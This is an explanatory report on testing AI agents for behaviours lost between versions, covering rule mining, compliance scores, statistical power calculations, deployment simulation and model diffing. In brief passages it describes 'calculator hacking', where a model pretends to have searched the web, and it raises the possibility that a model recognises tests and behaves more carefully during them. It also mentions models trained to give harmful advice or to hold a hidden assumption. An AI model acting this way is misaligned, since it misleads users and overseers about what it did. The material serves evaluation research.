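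Rules can also come from the agent's instructions. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience*, takes only rules stated directly in the prompt, the tool descriptions or the user's task, including rules about the order of actions. This keeps out invented rules, but it also misses habits that nobody wrote down, such as asking about gifts without being told to. *AgenTest* adds candidate rules from a language model's general knowledge and drops those that depend on things absent from the agent's environment. It might propose that the agent should ask about gifts, but only the baseline can show that the old agent did.

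### How many alarms a mined rule raises

By the rule of three, a rule that held in 60 of 60 baseline runs may still fail in up to 5% of normal runs. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a month, that one rule could raise up to 50 false alarms.

With several rules, false alarms add up. Suppose the 25 mined rules each fail in 1% of normal runs, independently of each other. The chance that a normal run breaks at least one is

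1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

so about 220 of 1,000 normal runs would raise an alarm. The real figure would be lower, because rules about the same event tend to fail together, but an engineer would still stop reading the alarms within a week.

Mining makes this worse because it selects the habits that happened to appear in every recording. A habit that the agent shows in 95% of runs has a 4.6% chance of appearing in all 60 recordings. If the agent had 200 such habits, about nine would pass as perfect rules by luck. The shop can find many of these false rules by testing the mined rules on a second set of baseline runs. Recording 300 runs instead of 60 also helps, since a rule that never failed in 300 runs should raise at most about ten alarms per 1,000 runs.

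Even an unreliable rule can reveal a large change. If a rule normally fails in 5% of runs and the new version breaks it in all 1,000, the difference is clearly not noise. The shop should therefore track how often each rule fails, and raise an alarm over a single run only when the violation is serious, such as a refund without an identity check. A person should also read the mined rules before using them, because a miner can't distinguish safeguards from accidental habits. If the old agent always fetched each order twice, the miner would make that a rule too.

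### AgentLTL

Elkoussy and Perez's system, published in July 2026, turns a set of rules into a score. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the weighted share of rules that a run satisfies:

compliance = 1 − (weights of violated rules) / (weights of all rules)

The rules have weights of 3 for a required number of calls, 3 for the order of two calls and 4 for the whole sequence. Suppose the refund shop writes one count rule for each of its five steps, one order rule for each of the four neighbouring pairs, and one sequence rule. The weights add up to 31. A run without the policy lookup breaks one count rule, two order rules and the sequence rule, so its compliance is 1 − 13/31, or about 0.58. A run that harmlessly swaps the lookup with fetching the order breaks one order rule and the sequence rule, so its compliance is about 0.77. Alignment fitness ranked these two runs the other way round,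 at 0.89 for the omission and 0.80 for the swap.

In AgentLTL, the rule that one call comes before another is false if either call is missing. This avoids vacuous satisfaction, but a run in which the agent rightly declines a refund then fails the rule "policy before refund". The same run passes under the usual form of precedence, ¬refund W policy, so the shop has to know which meaning its software uses.

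The benchmark has twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches, at five levels of difficulty, and the correct traces contain between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so a model can't guess the procedure from general knowledge. Elkoussy and Perez ran seven models 360 times each under three conditions. In the baseline condition, they scored the runs afterwards. Under "block-and-warn", if a call broke a rule, the harness blocked it and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. Under "soft-block", the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

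| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised average compliance from 0.76 to 0.85, although the share of correct answers rose by only about two percentage points. Compliance rose for five of the seven models, most for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had the lowest initial score, and fell slightly for the two with the highest initial scores. Soft-block lowered average compliance slightly, to 0.75, because an agent can't recover from a mistake after its run has ended.

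Correct answers and correct procedure often did not go together. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94% of tasks correctly but passed only 15% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score but answered only 43% of tasks correctly. Most of the lost compliance came from calls made in the wrong order. The models passed between 86% and 98% of the checks on the number of calls, so the benchmark provides more evidence about steps done out of order than about missing steps.

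Enforcement can also hide the loss of a behaviour. If the harness blocks the refund and returns an instruction to read the policy first, the new agent will probably do so, and its trace will contain the same kind of lookup as the old agent's. The customer is better off, but a comparison of tool calls will show no change. The harness should therefore record every block, and the shop should count each one as an omission. Blocking doesn't help with the missing note, because there is no call to block. It can also do damage if it stops a transaction halfway.

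### Rules that a language model judges

For events without a tool name, such as the gift question, the shop could use Alamdari and colleagues' approach, in which a language model labels each step with the events that occurred in it and a program checks the order of the labels.

The tests used logs from three text-based simulations in which agents delivered packages, cooked meals or did science experiments. When small models only labelled events and the program checked the rules, this combination found violations more accurately than the largest models did by judging whole logs. Giving the largest models the correct labels for every step didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was probably keeping track of order over time. The comparison slightly favours the program, because the correct verdicts came from the same program with perfect labels. A model that read an ambiguous English rule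 differently would have been marked wrong.

*VIGIL* (2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into temporal rules, which a program then checks. It caught 69 of 72 runs that broke a rule and raised 8 false alarms on 80 good runs. An AI judge with the full context missed 24 violations that depended on order or timing. The false alarms arose when the model translated an instruction too broadly or into the wrong temporal form.

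AgentScope, which Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, presented in September 2026, gives the language model a larger role. Its "neural invariants" are rules in which a model decides whether a condition holds. One of them requires that each action fit the purpose stated in the step before it:

violation = there is an action whose preceding purpose p satisfies ¬aligned(p, action)

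The function "aligned" prompts a model to judge whether the type of action and the choice of tool suit the purpose, and whether the action advances the task. This prompt can express conditions that a list of tool names can't. For example, if the refund agent writes "I will check the policy" and then issues the refund, the model can detect the mismatch. But if the agent never mentions the policy, the refund doesn't contradict any stated purpose, so there is no such mismatch to detect.

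AgentScope converts a run into a graph of annotated steps, checks for ten kinds of failure, and picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome. Bi and colleagues tested it on 303 runs into which they had inserted failures. Depending on the model, it identified the exact step in 28% to 35% of runs and the kind of failure in 42% to 46%. An AI judge given a single prompt identified the step in 2% to 4% and the kind of failure in 18% to 21%. AgentScope had an advantage in this test because the inserted failures followed the same ten categories as its invariants. On 184 runs that other researchers had annotated, its lead was smaller, and with GPT-5.1 it sometimes did worse than a judge that went through the run step by step.

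AgentScope explains runs that have already failed, so these results don't show that it would notice a skipped lookup in a run with a correct refund. It is also slow, taking about 25 seconds to analyse a run of 4 steps and about 750 seconds, with 242 model calls, to analyse one of 120 steps. A program can check a precedence rule on either run almost instantly and get the same result every time. The shop would do best to use ordinary rules for tool calls and reserve the language model for events that those rules can't identify by name.

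### Only recorded events can appear in a rule

With mining, the shop doesn't have to name the behaviour that might disappear, but someone still has to choose which events to record. The miner will never produce the gift rule from tool names alone, however many runs it has. It needs one label for gift orders and another for the question. Alamdari and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, since it can be hard to determine everything that needs a label.

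Labels that are too broad also cause errors. In part of their study, Huang and colleagues used software to learn event groups from the traces, then tested the rule that an agent must look something up between two changes. In one telephone support run, the software had put restarting the phone in the same group as testing whether it could send picture messages. The monitor therefore counted the test as a second change and reported a violation, although the agent was only checking the phone.

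The same study tested a rule close to the refund shop's, "no change before a lookup". Failed runs broke it 34.5% of the time and successful runs 9.3%, which implies that about a third of the runs that broke it still succeeded. With groups this broad, some of those runs may have skipped a lookup without failing, while others may have changed nothing.

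## Comparing how often each behaviour occurs

The old refund agent asked its gift question on 48 of 50 gift orders. Suppose the new version asks it on 40 of 50. No single run shows a loss, because the old version also skipped the question now and then. The only sign is the fall in the rate from 96% to 80%. Many of an agent's behaviours occur in most runs but not all, so a tester has to count them in both versions and work out whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

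The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the old and the new version on the same requests, with the same stored tool results.
2. In each trace, note which types of event occurred, and which ordered pairs ("the agent read the policy at some point before it issued the refund").
3. For each event and each pair, divide the number of runs that contain it by the number of opportunities.
4. Test whether the two versions' rates differ by more than chance.
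5. Correct the results for the number of tests.

It is worth counting ordered pairs of actions as well as single actions, because an agent may still perform an action but at a different point in the run. If the new version reads the policy after the refund in 30% of its runs, the count of policy lookups stays the same, but the share of runs with the pair "policy, then refund" falls from 100% to 70%.

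The tester should define opportunities for a behaviour by the request, not by what the agent did. For example, an order is a gift whichever version handles it, so both versions have the same denominator. Some behaviours decline gradually before they disappear, as file reads per edit did in the Claude Code case of 2026. For those, the tester compares the average amount per run instead of the share of runs that show the behaviour.

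For the gift question, the usual test divides the difference between the rates by its standard error. The two versions together asked the question on 88% of gift orders, so the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or about 0.065. The difference of 0.16 is 2.46 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time. On its own, that is fairly good evidence of a loss.

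### How many opportunities a comparison needs

Before running anything, the shop can calculate how many opportunities it needs per version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one. The value of z₁ depends on how many false alarms the shop accepts, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a loss that really happened, and is 0.84 for 80% power. For a fall from 95% to 80%:

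n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.0225 ≈ 73

That number applies to one behaviour chosen in advance, but the procedure tests every event and every pair. An agent with 14 types of event has 14 single counts and 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs, so the shop runs about 200 tests. At 5% significance, about ten of them would raise a false alarm even if the agent had not changed.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 200 tests must reach 0.05/200, or 0.00025. This raises z₁ from 1.96 to 3.66, and n from 73 to about 187. Running 200 tests instead of one therefore requires only about 2.6 times as many opportunities. The gift question's result, at 1.4%, would no longer count as a detection.

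*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a testing tool of the same name, uses Holm's slightly less strict version. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. A shop that can accept a few false alarms could instead use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

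The size of the fall matters far more than the number of tests:

| Fall in rate | Opportunities per version, one test | Opportunities per version, 200 tests | Ordinary runs for 200 tests if 5% call for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 80% | 73 | 187 | 3,740 |
| 95% to 90% | 432 | 1,116 | 22,320 |
| 50% to 35% | 167 | 431 | 8,620 |

If only 5% of runs call for a behaviour, even a single test takes about 1,460 ordinary runs per version to collect 73 opportunities. A complete loss can be detected with far fewer opportunities. If the agent goes from asking the gift question 96% of the time to never asking it, an exact test needs only about ten gift orders per version, even after correcting for 200 tests.

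AgentAssay uses the same formula with a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall and needs about 58 opportunities instead of 73. But it reports a regression only if the observed fall is also at least as large as the smallest fall the tester wants to catch. If that minimum is 15 points and the true fall is exactly that, the observed fall will be smaller about half the time. The power can't be higher than the chance of meeting this second condition, so it is near 50% however many runs the formula recommends, although Bhardwaj argues that it stays at the intended level. A team that uses this rule should set the minimum well below the fall it cares about.

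### What pairing saves

When both versions handle the same requests, the tester can compare them request by request. A request on which both versions ask the gift question, or both skip it, gives no information about which version asks more often. The test then uses only the requests on which they differ. Let a be the share of requests on which only the old version shows the behaviour, and b the share on which only the new one does:

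n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a + b − (a − b)²] / (a − b)²

How much this saves depends on why the agent skips the step. Suppose the old version skips it at random on 5% of requests and the new version at random on 20%. Then a is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 and b is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, and the formula gives 73 again. Pairing has saved nothing. If instead certain requests cause the skips, and the new version skips all those that the old one skipped plus another 15%, then a is 0.15 and b is zero. The shop needs only about 45 requests, a saving of 38%. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these cases. (These formulas are approximations, and exact tests need somewhat more runs.)

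Pairing also keeps differences between samples from being mistaken for a change in the agent, an advantage the formula doesn't include. Two separate random samples of 1,000 requests might contain 40 and 60 gift orders, or one might have more difficult orders than the other. Using the same requests on both sides of the comparison removes these differences.

Running each request many times is a poor substitute for collecting more requests. Suppose eight gift orders are run ten times each, and the new version skips the question only when the order includes a greeting card. The estimated rate then depends mostly on how many of the eight orders include a card. Running 80 different orders once each would give a better estimate with the same number of runs.

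### Stopping early

The shop may not need all its planned runs if the result is clear early. It can't repeat an ordinary significance test after every run and stop at the first alarm, because each extra test adds to the risk of a false one. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, accounts for repeated testing.

The test uses a running score to compare two hypotheses, for example that the new version still shows the behaviour 95% of the time, or that its rate has fallen to 80%. The score starts at zero, and after each trial the tester adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 if the new version shows the behaviour, or ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39 if it doesn't. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the tester reports a loss when the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and accepts the new version when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. Testing continues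 while the score is between these two values.

Two skips at the start are therefore enough to report a loss, and ten runs in a row with the behaviour are enough to accept the version. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 14 opportunities on average. Part of the reduction from 73 comes from treating the old rate of 95% as exactly known. On that assumption, even a test of fixed size would need fewer than 25 opportunities. If the baseline contains only 60 runs, the old rate could easily be 90%, and the test would compare the new version with the wrong rate.

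In Bhardwaj's experiments, the sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, or 78% fewer. But every run in that comparison passed, so the score moved by the same amount each time and the test always stopped at about the same point. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many runs the method would save on an agent whose rate is near the limit.

### Behavioural fingerprints

Another way to avoid 200 separate corrections is to do one test on a summary of the whole run. AgentAssay reduces each trace to a "behavioural fingerprint" of 14 numbers, which describe:

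- how the agent's calls are spread over its tools
- the length of the trace, the nesting of tool calls and the number of branches
- the length and complexity of the final output
- the mix of actions, such as reasoning, calling a tool and replying
- whether errors occurred, and how often the agent recovered from them
- the total cost and the average cost per step.

The tester calculates the average fingerprint of each version and compares the two averages with Hotelling's test, which extends the familiar t-test to several numbers at once:

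T² = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × dᵀS⁻¹d

Here d is the list of differences between the averages, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies between runs and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot and avoids counting the same change twice when two numbers rise and fall together.

Suppose the shop has 20 runs per version and, for simplicity, uses only two numbers that vary independently. The trace gets shorter by one step on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the final answer gets longer by 20 words, with a standard deviation of 100. The trace length contributes 10 × (1/0.5)² = 40 to T², and the answer length contributes 10 × (20/100)² = 0.4. The total of 40.4 is far above the 5% threshold of about 6.7, almost entirely because of the missing step.

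A single test gives only one result, so when T² is high, someone still has to look at the separate counts to find out what changed in the runs. A new model that writes longer answers or costs more per step can also set off the alarm, even if it hasn't lost any behaviour. The gift question counts as just another reply, so losing it would hardly change the fingerprint.

AgentAssay also simplifies the fingerprint before the test, keeping only the combinations of numbers that account for 95% of the variation between runs. This could hide the losses that matter most. If the old agent read the policy once in every run and its runs were all alike, the number recording its use of the policy tool would not vary. A simplification based only on those runs could discard that number, and the test would then miss a fall to zero that a simple count of policy lookups would catch.

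Bhardwaj reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes, while pass/fail testing detected none. The experiment used four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on online shopping, customer support and coding tasks. It ran each testing method 25 times on each of ten combinations of model and task.

This experiment did not include simulated regressions. The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so zero detections was the correct result for pass/fail testing. AgentAssay includes operators that deliberately damage an agent's prompt or tools, but Bhardwaj says experiments with induced regressions are still in preparation. The paper doesn't identify a known change that the fingerprints should have found, so nobody can tell how much of the 86% is false alarms. Comparing an unchanged agent with itself would have provided the false alarm rate.

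The paper also reports the same result as 86% in a table and 79% in a chart. For the full system, it reports 94% in one place and 98% in another, both without any new runs. The tool couldn't test a new version that way, because a comparison needs new runs from that version, according to Bhardwaj's own analysis. Bhardwaj both wrote and evaluated the tool. Comparing whole profiles of behaviour is a sound idea, but the 86% is not evidence that AgentAssay finds lost behaviours.

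### Losses in one kind of request

The average can also obscure a loss that affects only some requests. Suppose 10% of refund requests concern electronics. The old version reads the policy in 98% of runs, and the new version still does so except on electronics, where the rate falls to 40%. The overall rate falls only to 92.2%, and the shop would need about 214 requests per version to detect the change. If it looked at electronics separately, it would need only about a dozen electronics requests per version.

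Testers call such a group of related requests a slice. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, measured how much slices can differ from the average. They used a coding agent that had to fix 500 known software problems, divided the problems into slices, and changed either the agent's model or its prompt:

| Change | Old success rate | New success rate | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
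| Devstral Small to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Three of the four changes raised the overall success rate, but each also made some slices worse. Even after the second prompt change, which raised success by almost 25 points, a fifth of the slices had more failures.

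Some of these losses are probably due to chance. Each slice contained only 5 to 19 problems, and Muse and colleagues counted a slice as regressed if its failure rate rose at all, so one extra failure was enough. They had also built the slices so that the old version solved either nearly all or nearly none of the problems in each. A slice with a perfect record can only stay the same or get worse, so even rerunning the old version would probably have made some slices look worse. They set the model's temperature to zero, which reduces this random variation but may not remove it.

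To build the slices, CASPER calculates ten numbers from each of the old version's traces, such as the share of turns the agent spends on testing and how closely it follows the planned order of work. An evolutionary search then tries many ways of dividing the problems to find slices that have similar traces and consistent results, and that differ clearly from each other. After a change, CASPER runs one to four problems from each slice on the new version and uses the results to decide which slices to test fully first.

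CASPER's order beat a random order by between 8% and 49% on a measure of how early the regressed slices appear. For the switch from Devstral to Kimi, the lead was 8% with one problem per slice and 37% with four. The improvement is useful, but four problems from each of 52 slices requires 208 of the 500 problems.

The refund shop can start with simpler slices, because it already knows that gifts, opened electronics and late returns matter. Automatic slices are more useful where nobody knows which kinds of request belong together. Both kinds of slicing multiply the number of tests, so ten slices turn the shop's 200 tests into 2,000. Detecting a fall from 95% to 80% in any one slice then takes about 236 opportunities, compared with 187 without slicing, and all 236 must come from that slice.

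### Where the requests come from

All these calculations assume that the test requests resemble the real ones. Requests that engineers write often don't, because they miss the same cases as the engineers' checks. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* lists test sets that don't match real traffic as a common mistake, and recommends logging everything so that developers can pick test cases from the logs. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures are "unknown unknowns" that appear only under the full range of real use.

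A request from a real customer doesn't depend on what the engineer thought of. OpenAI has developed this idea into a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
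2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Use fixed AI graders to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After the release, measure the same rates in real conversations and compare them with the estimates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information and leaving out users who had not allowed this use. The main test covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and they fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates. They also applied the method retrospectively to three earlier releases.

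OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, for behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, cover only some of these behaviours. On those, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the existing tests 54%. The simulation's median estimate of a behaviour's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

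The simulation was not clearly more accurate than the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. Its forecast was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4, and a planned statistical test showed no overall advantage. It did better on behaviours that changed in frequency by a factor of 1.5 or more, where it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. These are the cases that matter to a tester looking for a regression, who doesn't know in advance which they are.

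The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This resembles a silent omission because the search never took place. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the large errors, and without them the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

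The refund shop should do the same before it compares versions. It can rerun the old version on the requests it originally handled and count the behaviours. If the rate of policy lookups falls from 100% in the original traces to 90% in the rerun, something in the test set-up is responsible, and the shop should fix that before it attributes any difference to the new version.

Real requests also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly all traditional evaluation runs as tests. This matters for omissions because an agent that behaves more carefully during tests might read the policy then but skip it with real customers.

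OpenAI's study tracked things the models should not do, whereas the refund shop is looking for things its agent should do but no longer does. OpenAI expects the method to work for any property of a model's responses, but has not published results for lost behaviours. The method could also hide an omission because of where it cuts conversations. If the shop cuts a conversation after the old agent has read the policy, the new agent can see the policy text and has no reason to look it up. Similarly, the new agent won't ask the gift question if the customer has already answered it. The shop should therefore replay each request from the customer's first message.

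The new agent then needs simulated tools, because letting an untested version issue real refunds would be reckless. These tools must respond even to calls for which the shop has no stored result. Williams and colleagues faced this problem with about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI staff, and had another language model simulate the tools. They gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past calls with their results, and read-only access to online services. A second model was then asked to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose wrongly in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

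Companies outside the AI industry use simpler versions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customer-service runs before a release, with invented responses from any tool that would change a record. It reports that a batch of 100 runs takes less than ten minutes and that such batches have revealed behavioural regressions and failed tool calls. The simulations don't test the real systems behind the tools. By the formula above, 100 runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to about 83% in the rate of a single behaviour that every run calls for.

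A company that has no logs yet, or an outside auditor who can't see them, could start from public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present public conversations as a way to avoid the narrowness of hand-written prompts. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. Using WildChat, they still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

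Replayed requests also miss some cases. They reflect what customers wanted when they sent them, so few requests from June are about Christmas presents. Rare events may not appear, and OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Engineers still have to write requests for dangerous cases that haven't happened yet, such as a new kind of fraud.

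When a behaviour is merely uncommon, the shop can replay only the requests that call for it. At 50 gift orders a month, just under four months of logs contain the 187 it needs, and it can replay those on each version instead of 3,740 ordinary requests.

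## Finding differences that nobody thought to count

The shop can replay gift orders only because it already knows that the gift question matters. Nobody has identified some of its agent's other behaviours. Suppose the old refund agent often ended its message by advising customers to keep their proof of postage until the money arrived, and the new one doesn't. This advice involves no tool call, and no label or rule covers it. The same could be true of a clarifying question, or of a doubt the agent voices when a customer's story doesn't match the order.

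### Turning an absence into a presence

Anything the new version of an agent has stopped doing still appears in the old version's runs, so an engineer can find it by comparing the two. If the new version no longer gives advice about postage, for example, the comparison will show a sentence that recurs in the old messages and is missing from the new ones. An engineer who read only the new runs would have to think of everything a good message might contain to notice that the advice was missing.

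A language model can do this search too. Researchers call it model diffing, after the diff tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed.

The reversal doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. The models in AbsenceBench also had the original text beside the shortened copy and still had trouble listing what was missing. Finding a lost habit is easier because it is missing from many runs, so a model has many chances to notice.

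### Proposing differences in words and testing them

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a method that first proposes differences and then tests them. It compares an original model with a changed one:

1. Group the prompts by topic.
2. Give both models the same prompts and record their answers.
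3. Split each group's prompts into two parts. From the first part, show a strong language model 20 answers from each model, and ask it to describe in at most 100 words how their content differs.
4. From the second part, show a cheaper model one answer at a time, together with the description. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model.
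5. Test whether the original model's answers score higher than the changed model's by more than chance.

The split is essential because any two sets of 20 answers differ in something, so the strong model will always have a difference to report. A difference that arose by chance won't help anyone tell the models apart on new prompts. All answers to the same prompt stay in the same part, because otherwise the test might include near copies of the answers used to write the description.

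Step 4 produces an AUROC, which here is the chance that a random answer from the original model scores higher than a random one from the changed model. Because the method tests many descriptions, Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the confirmed differences to 5%.

Even a confirmed description may be partly wrong, since the test shows only that it helps a model tell the two versions apart. For example, the description "the old agent gives advice about postage and writes in full sentences, while the new one uses bullet points" could pass because of the bullet points alone, even if the claim about postage is false. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions often bundle several differences. The shop should therefore split each description into single claims and count how often each one holds in both versions.

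Counting also takes far fewer answers when a behaviour is rare. Suppose the advice about postage appears in 5% of old messages and in no new ones. A scorer that gives those messages the top score and scores the rest at random has an AUROC of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. The paper's planning formula for the number of scored answers is

N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 × (AUROC − 0.5)²)

For a single one-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, this gives about 3,300 answers. Under the same conditions, counting whether each message contains the advice takes only about 118 messages per version. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 scored answers per description, so their tests could reliably detect only moderate or large differences.

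### What the method found

The researchers first tried the method on differences they had created. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each of 36 personas, using prompts on other subjects. In every run, at least one confirmed description identified the persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups revealed the persona, but only 10% did for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed.

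They then examined three real changes. In reasoning distillation, a small Llama model had learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In knowledge editing, the researchers overwrote ten facts inside another Llama model. In unlearning, a third had gone through training meant to make it forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences over three runs:

| Change | Statements about values and personality (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences (50 groups) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15 groups) |
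|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Knowledge editing is the most instructive case for a tester because the written answers changed much more than a conventional test showed. That test measured how likely the model was to agree with each statement, and it found almost no change, with an average shift of about 0.015. In its written answers, the edited model often digressed into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, perhaps because one of the new facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also replied to statements about anxiety and distress in a clinical voice, with diagnoses and named scales. This loss of empathy was easy to describe because the original model had answered such statements with empathetic first-person stories.

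The unlearned model came closer to silent omission. It often left a blank or gave a generic reply where the original model had completed a sentence with concrete details and an explanation. The effect was mild, with an average AUROC of 0.59 for the confirmed differences.

The zero in the table suggests that the method doesn't find differences everywhere, although comparing an unchanged model with itself would be a cleaner check. The counts also depend on which model does the scoring. For knowledge editing, the method confirmed an average of 29 differences across the three sets of prompts with the usual scorer, but 14 and 17 with two others. A shop could afford to use several scorers, since each description costs about nine cents to propose and test.

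A more serious problem for finding lost caveats is that the researchers cut off answers in the three case studies at 112 tokens, or perhaps 80 words, so the comparison would not have included advice at the end of a longer message. The refund shop should compare complete messages.

### Language models against sparse autoencoders

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding differences between two models' written answers. One uses only language models. For each of 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, a language model lists how the two answers differ. Software then groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in one sentence of the form "model A does X more than model B".

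The other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a language model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a kind of punctuation. In this study, a separate Llama model processed the answers from both models, and the method searched for features that were active more often in one set than in the other. Because the method needs only the answers, it works even when the models being compared are closed.

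The sentence form suits the search for losses, because it turns a habit that has disappeared into something the old model "does more". The researchers judged the sentences by five measures:

- Accuracy is how often the behaviour appears more strongly in the predicted model's answer, among the new prompts on which it appears at all.
- Frequency is the share of new prompts on which it appears.
- Interestingness is how much the difference would matter to a practitioner if it were real.
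- Abstraction is how far the sentence goes beyond single words and symbols.
- Acceptance is the share of sentences that hold up on the data that suggested them.

Earlier work combined the first two measures into one score, equal to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). A caveat that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the old model's answer, scores 0.1, the same as a vague difference that applies to every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. Keeping the measures separate lets a tester pick out behaviours that are rare but clearly belong to one version.

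The first of three experiments used a Qwen model that gave harmful advice after other researchers had trained it on risky financial advice. Both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method reported that answers had also become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. Such short answers have probably lost many caveats too, but the drop in length doesn't show which ones.

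The second experiment used a Gemma model that had learned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption, but both reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and repetition.

The third experiment compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a newer preview. Both methods detected that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed a rise from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The language-model method also reported that the preview wrote continuous narrative less often than the stable version. Average accuracy was 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with at least 87% in the other two experiments. This lower accuracy matters to the refund shop because an ordinary update resembles the third experiment more than the first two.

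Overall, the methods were about equally accurate and interesting. The language-model method usually had a higher acceptance rate and produced more abstract sentences. For instance, it reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. A shop looking for lost advice or questions would probably do better with the language-model method, which is also simpler to set up.

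### Comparing models from the inside

A developer who has the models' weights can compare their internal features directly instead of comparing their answers. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) and its technical paper, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), present a way to do this for models with different architectures. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one list of features for two models. An ordinary crosscoder tends to treat features as shared even when only one model has them, so the new tool divides its list into three parts, one for shared features and one for each model's unique features.

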